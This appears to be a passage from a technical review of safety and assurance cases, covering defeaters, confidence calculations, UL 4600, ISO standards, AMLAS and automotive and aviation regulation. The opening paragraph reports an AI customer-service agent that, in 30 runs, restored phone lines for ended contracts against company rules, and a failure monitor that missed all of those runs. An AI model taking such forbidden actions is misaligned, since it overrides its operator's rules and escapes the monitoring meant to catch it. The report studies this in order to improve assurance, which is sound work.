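Huang gives a measured example of shared evidence from 456 recorded runs of an AI customer-service agent for a phone company. The benchmark marked 231 runs as failures. Huang then trained a monitor on the benchmark's verdicts to give early warning of failures. The benchmark and the monitor both flagged 161 of the runs, compared with about 93 if their verdicts had been independent. This agreement doesn't confirm the benchmark, because the monitor was trained on its verdicts. Huang counts sources that share labels as a single source of evidence. The monitor caught none of the 30 runs in which the agent restored a phone line even though the records showed that its contract had ended, which the company's rules forbid.

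### Whether to merge the evidence at all

Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers should not combine proofs, statistics, simulations and field observations into a single confidence score, because these kinds of evidence differ fundamentally in strength. They want engineers to state what each claim depends on and where it stops being valid. A single figure can easily hide this. The braking study's 94.59%, for example, depends on a test count, several theorems, two suppliers' guarantees and an assumed figure for the brakes.

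The objection is convincing for scores without a clear meaning. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), Xiaofei Zhao combines two models' robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 by taking the smaller, calls this rule conservative, and also allows a weighted average. But if each score is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly, and the system needs both models to be right, the system could be right for as few as 40% of inputs.

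The union bound combines only statements of one kind, lower bounds on the probability that a contract holds. A proof enters the sum because it implies such a bound, not because someone gave it a high score. Huang's method records the type of every claim, the system it concerns and the assumptions behind it. A proof adds no risk as long as its assumptions hold. A good result on a fixed set of tests doesn't provide a bound for ordinary use unless engineers can show that the tests represent that use. Each result also applies only to the system it describes. For example, Huang shows that a gate that blocks forbidden calls can guarantee that the agent never restores a line after its records show an ended contract, but this guarantee doesn't cover the same agent without the gate.

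An assurance case can answer most of the objection by publishing the calculation along with the total. Unlike a list of separate results, the calculation lets reviewers who doubt an input change it and see how much it matters. If the brakes in the braking study work in 95% of runs instead of 99%, the system's bound drops from 94.59% to 90.59%. Reviewers can't do this with doubts that have no number, such as whether the contracts leave out a hazard, so the assurance case has to record those separately.

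## Finding and recording doubts in the argument

The braking study's bound of 94.59% would be the same even if its contracts had left out an important hazard, so reviewers have to examine the argument around a calculation as well as the calculation itself. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) introduces a method that requires the argument to be "indefeasible", which means that no credible new information would change the decision. The argument may still contain doubts if the developers have identified them and are confident that they are too small to matter.

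### Checking the steps and the evidence

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Software can check validity because it depends only on how the claims fit together, but people have to judge soundness. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want every step between claims to be deductive. If the subclaims only make the parent claim likely, they argue, the step is wrong or a subclaim is missing.

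The step "The designers have dealt with every hazard on their list, so the car is safe" is invalid because the list may be incomplete. Assurance 2.0 adds the missing premise as a side-claim that the list contains every hazard and that the designers considered the hazards both individually and in combination. This makes the step deductive. The side-claim is still uncertain, but reviewers can now challenge it and demand evidence for it, such as records of the hazard analysis.

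Bloomfield and Rushby separate what a piece of evidence measures from what it is supposed to show. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat, and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that the engines needed the armour, even though the fuselage had more holes, because aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back and so were not counted.

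Evidence should also be hard to obtain if the claim is false. The mathematician I. J. Good measured this with

log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)],

which compares how likely the evidence *E* is if the claim *C* is true and if it is false. Suppose a good camera network passes a set of tests 99% of the time and a bad one passes 90% of the time. A reviewer who starts with even odds should then be only 52% sure that a network that passes is good. If a bad network passed only 5% of the time, the same result would justify 95%. More tests of the same kind add little once the first ones have succeeded, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for a different kind of evidence.

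### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in an assurance case. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, distinguish three kinds, which could look like this for the braking system:

- **Rebutting a claim:** The brakes achieve 8 m/s², unless the tyres are worn.
- **Undermining evidence:** The network passed its tests, but the car contains a different version.
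- **Undercutting a step:** Every doubt on the list has an answer, but the list may be incomplete.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, by Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), explains how to handle defeaters. A new defeater makes the claim it affects "unsupported", along with every higher claim that relies on that one. The developers then investigate. If the defeater is wrong, they refute it and keep the refutation as a comment for later readers. If it is right, they change the argument, and perhaps the car, unless the flaw is small enough to accept as a residual doubt.

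A failed subclaim makes the claim above it unsupported, but not false. If someone finds a mistake in the proof about the brake filter, for example, the filter may still work.

Eliminative argumentation builds an entire case this way. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein adapted the idea from Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate it with a newly installed electric light. The electrician starts from the claim "The light is faulty" and has to rule out a bad bulb, a bad switch and bad wiring, because any one of them would make the light faulty.

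The method depends on a complete list of doubts. A list that covers only whether the bulb, switch and wiring work today would miss the possibility that the bulb burns out next week. Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that listing doubts only replaces the question "Do the subclaims support the claim?" with "Have we found all the doubts?"

Proofs and tests can answer the same doubt. In one example, the doubt is that a sorting routine contains a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together justify moderate confidence that it doesn't, and a formal proof would raise that confidence to high. These levels are engineering judgements, and the reasons for them belong in the case.

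### The top of the braking case

Suppose that a manufacturer presents this argument:

- **Claim:** The car keeps a safe distance from the road user ahead in at least 94% of runs.
- **Step:** It does so if perception, the brake filter and the brakes all meet their contracts.
- **Side-claim:** The contracts cover every kind of road user in the ODD.

A proof covers perception in 35% of runs, tests support 93% accuracy in the others, and the brakes work in at least 99%, which gives a bound of 94.45% for the whole car. Reviewers then raise three defeaters:

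| Defeater | Target | Response | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification omits cyclists | Side-claim | Wider specification, new scenarios with cyclists | Road users nobody thought of, such as horse riders |
| The laser's guarantee lapses in spray | Assumption of the perception proof | Measurements behind lorries, no use of the proof on wet roads | Splashes from a puddle on a dry road |
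| The team used the tests to tune the network | Test evidence | New random tests from a separate team | Differences between the simulator and the road |

The omission of cyclists affects the proof about perception. The radar's guarantee requires a wide vehicle ahead, so this proof cannot cover runs behind a cyclist. The proof about the brake filter is unaffected because it is about numbers, whatever object they describe. As with the faulty specifications in software proofs, the proof checker could not detect the omission.

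The spray defeater exposes a poorly worded condition. The laser's maker guarantees its accuracy "without rain or snow", but a lorry can throw up spray long after the rain has stopped. If measurements confirm that spray blinds the laser, the manufacturer has to exclude wet roads from the proof and rely on tests for them instead.

Tuning on the test set makes the original result almost worthless as evidence, so a separate team has to run new tests. A reviewer could raise a second-level defeater by suggesting that the tuning team had also seen the new tests. Access records showing that the team had not seen them would refute this defeater.

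Suppose cyclists and wet roads reduce the share of runs that the proof covers from 35% to 25%, and the new tests support perception accuracy of only 91% in the rest. Perception is then accurate in at least 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.91, or 93.25%, of runs, and the bound for the whole car is 92.25%. The manufacturer has to improve the network or lower the claim to 92%.

Assurance 2.0 requires developers to show that each remaining doubt, listed in the last column, poses a risk below a threshold, considering how likely they are to have misjudged it and the worst that could then happen. Small doubts can add up, so developers also have to limit the total. For warnings from a code analyser that need manual review, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that "10 might be OK, but not 100". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that the method leaves the thresholds to its users. Two teams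 can therefore follow it correctly and disagree about whether the doubt about horse riders can be accepted as residual or is a reason not to sell the car.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater's rationale, assumptions and possible impact, especially for defeaters that developers dismiss. Without these records, developers can fill a case with objections that are easy to refute, which makes the argument look better tested than it is.

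### Numbers for confidence

The 92.25% in the example is part of the claim, and engineers can check it against test results. Many researchers have also tried to calculate how confident a reviewer should be that the whole argument is right. Graydon and Holloway (2016) at NASA examined 12 such techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five use Bayesian networks, one uses weighted averages, and six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which represent uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief.

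For each technique, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce its inventors' example and then changed the inputs to see whether the output stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 techniques. Two of the other three had no example that they could reproduce, and the third had one that was not suited to variation.

In six techniques, good evidence for some claims could hide bad evidence for another. Graydon and Holloway tested one of these techniques on an argument that covered 21 hazards. When the evidence for every hazard was good, the technique rated support for the safety claim at 0.801 out of 1. When they replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that pointed strongly the other way, the rating fell only to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable.

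They then described 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. The rating dropped to 0.079, and the argument became unacceptable. Three techniques were this sensitive to how analysts happened to divide up the hazards.

Another technique barely reacted to doubts about the list of hazards:

| Confidence that the list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
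|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

A fourth example is a questionnaire about the people who compiled a hazard log. It asks whether information on their competence exists, but not whether they are competent. A log compiled by two engineers with a long record of incompetence could therefore receive a very high rating.

Only two of the techniques came with any empirical evaluation. One evaluation was an experiment with 31 students, whose answers also helped set the technique's parameters. The other was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the second technique would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway conclude that, until better evidence exists, nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

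### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that most of the implausible results come from applying numbers to unsound arguments. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers resolve the defeaters and check that the argument is sound before they calculate confidence. Reviewers would reject the argument with strong evidence against one hazard without calculating a number for it.

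The two also give up their own earlier rules, which multiplied the confidence in the subclaims or added up the doubts. Both made confidence in the top claim very low in any large argument. Adding up the failure rates of a car's parts is still correct, because every part has to work. But subclaims can also support a claim in other ways, so the new method uses different rules:

- **Different methods for the same claim:** Multiply the doubts, as with two independent legs. A 5% doubt after testing and a 10% doubt after code analysis leave 0.5%.
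- **Separate cases, such as different hazards:** Take an average weighted by risk. If three cases carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in them is 90%, 95% and 80%, the result is 90.5%.

In both cases, reviewers then multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim. This fixes the hazard list example. With 90% confidence in the other claims, the final figure is 89.9% if reviewers are almost certain the list is complete, 76.5% if they are 85% confident, and 0.09% if they are 0.1% confident.

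Graydon and Holloway object that dividing up hazards can raise the average confidence. The plain average of 95% and 50% is 72.5%, but if analysts split the stronger claim into ten claims of 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because confidence in each smaller claim would normally be different. Using the weights is a better answer, because the result stays at 72.5% if the ten new claims share the weight of the old one.

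However, the new method can also produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the testing and code analysis above with 90% confidence in the side-claim that the two are diverse and independent. They get about 89.5% and take this to show that diversity adds little here. But testing alone had already justified 95%, and adding evidence from code analysis should not reduce that, even if the two overlap.

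The reply also doesn't provide what Graydon and Holloway mainly asked for, which was evidence that typical analysts would reach similar and accurate numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples instead. They recommend treating the numbers as subjective judgements that help developers compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth gathering.

One of their formulas shows why confidence in the argument matters even if nobody can measure it well. If *P* is the probability that the argument is right, the overall risk is

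*R* = *P* × *R*(right) + (1 − *P*) × *R*(wrong).

Suppose the car misses 0.1% of emergencies if the argument is right and 10% if it is wrong, and reviewers are 95% confident that it is right. The expected miss rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. Most of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so further tests that reduce only the 0.1% would hardly lower the total.

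### Nimrod and the case against safety cases

In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. In a 2009 review for the British government, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave judged that this safety case had missed the key dangers and that a careful one would have been the best chance to prevent the accident. BAE Systems, which prepared much of the safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

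In a passage that Diemert and colleagues quote, Haddon-Cave blames a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. The people involved thought they were "merely documenting something which they already knew".

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in traditional hazard analysis. She also objected that most papers on safety cases explain how to write them or offer opinions, without testing whether safety cases work.

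Defenders of safety cases can point out that the Haddon-Cave review recommended keeping them, but making them shorter, concentrating them on the main risks and renaming them "risk cases". Defeaters and eliminative argumentation directly address Leveson's criticism by making the search for flaws part of the method. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars and other critical uses, switched to the eliminative method for its 2018 certification and reported that it made the assurance case "more honest". This is a company's account of its own product, but its earlier cases had already satisfied the auditors, so the change was not an easier way to get certified.

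A team that is convinced its aircraft is safe can dismiss defeaters too easily. An outside reviewer helps, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for independent assessment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds that reviewers should ideally judge the remaining risk and find the weakest parts of the argument before they read the developer's assessment, so that it doesn't bias them.

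There is still little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. The fall in British offshore accidents after Piper Alpha may have had other causes, and commercial aviation achieved its excellent record largely with guidelines such as DO-178C instead of safety cases. Graydon and Holloway explain that a better study would be difficult because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. The available evidence doesn't show whether safety cases work better or worse than other methods of careful safety engineering. The stronger reason to use a safety case for a hybrid argument is that it lets reviewers check that the proofs assume no more than the tests support.

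### Language models as authors and reviewers

Language models can now draft assurance cases and suggest defeaters. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), most earlier research used OpenAI's GPT models for one of these two tasks, and none had used a language model to automate the review of a complete case. The paper attempts this for cases written in Goal Structuring Notation, using formal rules to guide the review.

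Language models seem suited to finding defeaters, because a person can easily reject a bad suggestion, while a good one may reveal a missing hazard. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls this approach promising but finds that the tools have limited coverage and still rely on human judgement. Rejecting suggestions also takes more work when a model produces hundreds of them. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses this by automating the assessment of the suggestions' quality.

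An automatic reviewer can miss faults, as AI judges of AI-written specifications did, and it may share the author's blind spots if the same model writes and reviews the case. Developers can measure how much their own reviewer misses by planting faults. For example, they could remove cyclists from a copy of the braking specification and check whether the reviewer flags the omission. They should also count how many false objections it raises about a sound case.

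Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues raise a different concern in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). A good safety case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system. It no longer is, because a language model can produce a coherent case that nobody at the company understands.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that the person who approves a system should also have to show that they understand it. They would explain the argument, reason with it, predict what the system will do, challenge the argument and revise it when something changes. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. For the braking system, a reviewer could ask what happens to the 92.25% if the laser's guarantee is false. Someone who understands the case would know that the perception proof no longer applies and that those runs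 need test evidence instead.

The team tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. Working through this example led them to change the decision, the system's design and the safety argument. They also devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether they can distinguish people who understand a safety case from people who have only read it.

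## What UL 4600 and other standards require

Standards and regulations increasingly require safety cases, although nobody has shown that safety cases prevent accidents better than other careful methods do. One such standard is UL 4600, which covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American standards body, first published it in April 2020. The third edition, dated 17 March 2023, is still current in late 2026.

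### A required argument without a pass mark

UL 4600 is goal-based, so it sets out what developers must show and lets them choose the technique. They must write a safety case, support it with evidence and have an independent assessor examine it. The standard sets no numerical pass mark. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that a vehicle counts as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, and that the developer's own safety case defines "acceptable". The standard's scope statement (UL, 2023) excludes the question of how much risk society should accept. An assessor can therefore object that a manufacturer has not justified a 94% target for keeping a safe distance, but can't look up the right figure in the standard.

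UL 4600 lists many topics, called prompt elements, including damaged sensors, biased training data and crowds at the scene of a fire. UL grades them from mandatory to recommended. Developers must argue that the risk is acceptable despite the prompt elements that apply, and must add any relevant topics that the standard omits.

Leaving a condition out of the ODD doesn't remove it from the safety case. In one of UL's examples, the ODD excludes snow. The developer must still argue that the vehicle can stop in its lane if snow falls unexpectedly, and that unexpected snow will be rare enough to keep the risk from such stops acceptable. A manufacturer that excluded rain from the braking system's ODD because the laser's guarantee doesn't cover it would have to make the same argument about a sudden shower.

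Koopman and Widen explain that this matters more without a driver because a pilot is supposed to keep an aircraft out of extreme weather, but a driverless car has to detect that it is leaving its ODD and respond safely. Stopping isn't always safe, since a car that stops because it can't handle a situation may block a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews.

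### Learned parts, tools, assessors and updates

The standard's rules for sensing, perception and machine learning follow the same pattern. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined the draft of the first edition, a claim that perception performs acceptably must include at least the rates of false negatives (objects the system misses) and false positives (objects it detects that aren't there). The draft doesn't limit either rate. Developers must also consider the effects of inaccurate simulations and of errors in test and training data.

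UL 4600 also covers tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is reliable enough for the way developers use it. In a hybrid argument, the tools include the proof checker, the compiler, the simulator and the software that labels test images. Tool qualification therefore covers much of a proof's trusted base, though not the specification.

The assessor must be independent but can work for the same company, and the company doesn't have to publish the safety case, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical content. Such an audit could confirm that every claim about the brake filter is linked to a proof, yet miss that the specification leaves out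 cyclists.

After release, developers have to track safety performance indicators, measurements that test whether claims in the safety case still hold. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) describe three questions that these should answer: whether the system behaves safely, whether the safety case's assumptions are true, and whether data from the field look as expected. The braking system could have these indicators:

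- how often the car comes within 5 m of the car ahead;
- how often the radar and laser readings differ by more than 0.2 m in good conditions;
- what share of drives takes place in the conditions that the perception proof covers.

The second indicator doesn't require knowing the true distance. If both sensors are within 0.1 m of it, as their makers guarantee in the braking study, their readings can't differ by more than 0.2 m. A larger difference means that at least one guarantee has failed. But the indicator misses cases where both sensors are wrong in the same direction.

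Indicators can also give warnings before any crash. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a ranking score where guessing would get 0.5, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832.

UL 4600 also covers updates, so a manufacturer that retrains the camera network has to revisit the safety case.

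### The neighbouring ISO documents

If a person drives the car, the effectiveness of its emergency braking is outside UL 4600's scope. The standard applies to the braking system only as part of a driverless vehicle. Four documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover other parts of the problem:

| Document | Subject | Example in the braking system |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in hardware and software | An error in the brake filter's code |
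| ISO 21448 (2022) | Insufficient specifications or performance without a fault | A camera that misjudges distances at dusk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles | Too few training images taken at dusk |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Complete automated driving systems | A driverless car's response when its camera fails |

ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, but a narrower one. Koopman and Widen note that it implicitly assumes a car is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people could control it, though the last is hard to rate when nobody is driving. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding.

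ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a requirement between redundant parts, which suits a learned planner with a verified monitor. They can assign the full ASIL D requirement to the monitor and develop the planner under ordinary quality management, as long as the two are sufficiently independent. A planner and monitor that rely on the same camera network don't meet this condition.

ISO 26262 also treats hazards one at a time. Each of a car's 50 hazards could be just below its limit while the total risk is still high. UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks across the whole vehicle, just as the union bound adds up the probabilities of individual failures.

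ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality. Under this standard, a specification that omits cyclists is insufficient even if the software implements it perfectly. A camera that works as designed can still perform insufficiently in a triggering condition such as low sun. Engineers search for unknown hazardous scenarios and reduce them until the remaining risk is reasonable. Koopman and Widen point out that this process assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before they release the car.

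ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS), applies these ideas to the development of an AI component. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the specification's main requirements. Developers must trace each requirement on the AI system to a vehicle requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. If the AI system meets a requirement for only some inputs, they must report this to the team responsible for the vehicle. In contract terms, that team must then add an assumption or find another way to handle the remaining inputs. ISO 26262 still applies to hardware faults and conventional software errors.

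ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from May 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of the complete driving system. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for self-driving vehicles and combines them with UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083.

### AMLAS, from the hazard to the road

None of these documents provides a ready-made argument about a neural network. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, comes closer, with a process and argument templates for each stage of development. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with a network that detects stop signs. Hawkins uses nearly the same example for ISO/PAS 8800. AMLAS has six stages:

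1. **Scoping:** Engineers describe the component, the system and the environment, and take over the safety requirements that the vehicle's hazard analysis assigns to the component. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 m of it and place it within 1.2 m of its true position.
2. **Requirements:** They translate these into measurable requirements on performance and robustness. The network needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare.
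3. **Data:** They collect data that are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. One set is for development, another for internal tests and a third for verification.
4. **Learning:** They train several networks, record the reasons for each design decision and use the internal tests to choose one.
5. **Verification:** They test the chosen network on the third set, which people outside the development team have collected. Where possible, they also prove properties of the network.
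6. **Deployment:** They install the network in the vehicle, check the assumptions they made during development, repeat the tests and plan how to monitor the network in use.

The AMLAS argument connects to the system's safety case in two places. The first is its top claim, that the component meets its assigned safety requirements in the defined environment. This claim explicitly assumes that the vehicle's safety process identified the right requirements, and the system case has to support that assumption. For the braking system, the system case would show that the car can stop in time if the distance error is at most 2 m, and the AMLAS argument would support the claim that perception achieves this accuracy. The second connection is in the sixth stage, where the system must respond safely if monitoring shows that an assumption no longer holds.

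AMLAS allows proofs in its fifth stage, provided the argument also shows that the proved property captures the intent of the requirement and that the formal model represents the network and its environment. In the example, the vehicle's software stores the network's parameters at lower precision to save computation. The installed network is therefore strictly different from the original, so the assurance case needs either an argument that the original proof still applies or a new run of the verifier on the installed network.

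The example also shows how easily a requirement can lose its meaning between stages. At 20 m/s and ten frames a second, a car captures 40 frames over the last 80 m. If the 95% applies to each sign, the network may miss the sign in two of those frames. If it is an average over all frames, a network that detects 19 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth also passes. Hawkins's version of the requirement on false detections is ambiguous too. Where no sign exists, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this permits false detections in 98% of frames, while Paterson and colleagues clearly require less than 1%.

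Mean average precision is a weak substitute for the original requirements, because it combines missed signs, false detections and inaccurate positions in one score. Hawkins acknowledges that developers must justify the threshold of 0.90. To support the safety claim, developers have to show that any network that violates the 1.2 m limit on position errors also fails to meet this threshold. Hawkins instead proposes showing the converse, that a position inaccurate enough to violate the threshold also violates the 1.2 m limit.

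Completeness is just as hard to achieve. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. One image of each of the 43 kinds of traffic sign in every combination would take 74,304 images, and the data set has about 52,000. Some combinations are impossible, and developers can generate artificial images for others, but they then need evidence that the artificial images resemble real ones.

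Paterson and colleagues recommend filling the verification set with difficult but realistic cases. This helps engineers find faults, but they need a second test set, drawn at random from the operational profile, to bound the failure rate.

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS in their safety case for SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system, and Paterson and colleagues cite that safety case as independent evidence that the method is usable. Developers have also applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system and to a program that recommends treatments for sepsis. The method focuses on networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and doesn't yet cover large language models.

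### Where the braking system's evidence belongs

For the braking system, each kind of evidence mainly falls under a different document:

| Evidence | Main documents | What the manufacturer still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the brake filter | ISO 26262 | The specification is right, and the tools and hardware are reliable |
| Tests of the camera network | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | The data represent the ODD and include triggering conditions |
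| Radar and laser guarantees | ISO 26262 for faults, ISO 21448 for performance | The guarantees' conditions hold in this car |
| Bound of 94.59% for the whole system | UL 4600, if the car is driverless | The remaining risk is acceptable |

ISO 26262 recommends formal verification for software at ASIL C and D, but a manufacturer can use other methods instead. A proof alone isn't enough to comply, because the manufacturer still has to test the software together with the hardware.

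The supplier's guarantee fits a provision of ISO 26262 for parts that suppliers develop without knowing the final vehicle. The supplier states what it assumes about the vehicle and the manufacturer checks that these assumptions hold, which makes the arrangement an assume-guarantee contract written in ordinary language.

UL 4600 recommends a total for the whole vehicle but doesn't prescribe the union bound, which was used to calculate the 94.59%, or any other rule for combining proofs with tests. The manufacturer also has to explain why a system that may come too close in one run out of 18 is acceptable, which would probably be impossible for a driverless car.

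### What outsiders can check about Waymo

Companies rarely publish complete safety cases, but some describe how they build them. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the robotaxi company divides its safety work into three layers, which cover the hardware, the car's driving behaviour and the operation of the fleet. Waymo analyses hazards, tests its cars in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, and monitors them in service. Before Waymo expands its service, managers consider all the results together and apply engineering judgement.

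Someone outside the company can check whether this list of methods omits an important one. But the framework doesn't provide the full hazard analysis, the perception system's error rates or the evidence behind each decision, so they can't follow the argument from the top claim to the test results.

Outsiders can check crashes more directly. US rules require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes the reports. Waymo publishes its cars' mileage. Researchers can use these figures to calculate crash rates and compare them with human drivers' rates, although Koopman and Widen warn that a fair comparison is difficult.

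Comparing a fleet's death rate with the national rate takes a very long time. About 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a fleet would need to drive about 230 million miles without a fatal crash to show at 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Its software would change many times along the way. Injuries are more common, so researchers can compare injury rates much sooner.

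Other companies have published even less specific material. Uber's self-driving unit released its "Safety Case Framework" for anyone to use in July 2019, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. A framework can help another company structure its argument, but it isn't evidence that a particular car is safe.

### The UN regulation and British law

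On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as "built around a safety-case approach". Manufacturers must also have a safety management system and monitor their vehicles after release. The regulators rely more on these elements than on fixed pass-fail tests.

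The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but doesn't provide for mutual recognition. The rules require a safety case. Officials expect them to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. They exclude driver assistance, so they wouldn't apply to emergency braking in a car with a human driver.

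Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes provisions requiring the safety case to explain how the tests provide "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and which measurements and targets the manufacturer used to judge this. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence, since Regulation 185 itself includes tests on real roads. A manufacturer could also test every combination of rain, fog and glare once, achieving full coverage of those conditions, and still not know how often the car fails in any of them.

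Regulators are still working out how to apply the rules to learned systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists several papers from October 2026, including one from Japan on end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Such a model has no interface where engineers could attach a separate contract for perception. A British paper discusses approving a supplier's driving system separately from the car and the risks of doing so: the requirements may be difficult to divide, suppliers could withhold information, and legal responsibility could become unclear.

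The Netherlands proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's internal processes, partly so that each model update would not need a new approval. The manufacturer would still need new test results for each retrained network.

Britain supported the UN rules, and a manufacturer that wants approval under Regulation 185 will need a safety case. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't explicitly require one. It sets the goal that self-driving vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves later regulations to specify what applicants must submit. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

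The United States doesn't have a general requirement either. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 for new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. A bill in Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require safety cases for automated trucks that cross state lines, according to UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600.

### Why aviation needs new rules for trained networks

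Under DO-178C, the guideline for aircraft software, developers must meet up to 71 objectives, depending on how serious a failure would be. They trace each requirement through the design to the source code, and trace the code back to the requirements. This helps them find missing functions and code with no corresponding requirement.

The DO-333 supplement lets developers use formal methods to meet some of these objectives. They can replace certain reviews and tests with proofs if they justify the method's assumptions and the method is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true. They still have to test the software on its target computer. Airbus has replaced some unit tests with proofs. The brake filter would suit this approach.

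A trained network breaks the chain of traceability from requirements to implementation. Engineers can trace its program code, which mostly multiplies and adds numbers, to a requirement such as "multiply these matrices correctly". But what the network recognises depends on its parameters, and no requirement specifies their individual values. A single parameter may affect how the network responds to pedestrians, lorries and shadows at once.

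Treating the parameters as a data file doesn't help much. DO-178C has rules for such files, but they require developers to check that each value is correct, and nobody knows the correct value of any individual parameter. Measuring how much code the tests run doesn't help much either. A test with a single image can run nearly every line of a network's code, because the same lines process every image.

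The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) proposes concentrating on the properties of the trained network and recommends that standards leave the choice of model and training method open. It also recommends that developers show that their verification results still hold after they install the network on its final hardware. It accepts that a network can remain a black box if the safety assessment doesn't require developers to explain its decisions or demonstrate its robustness.

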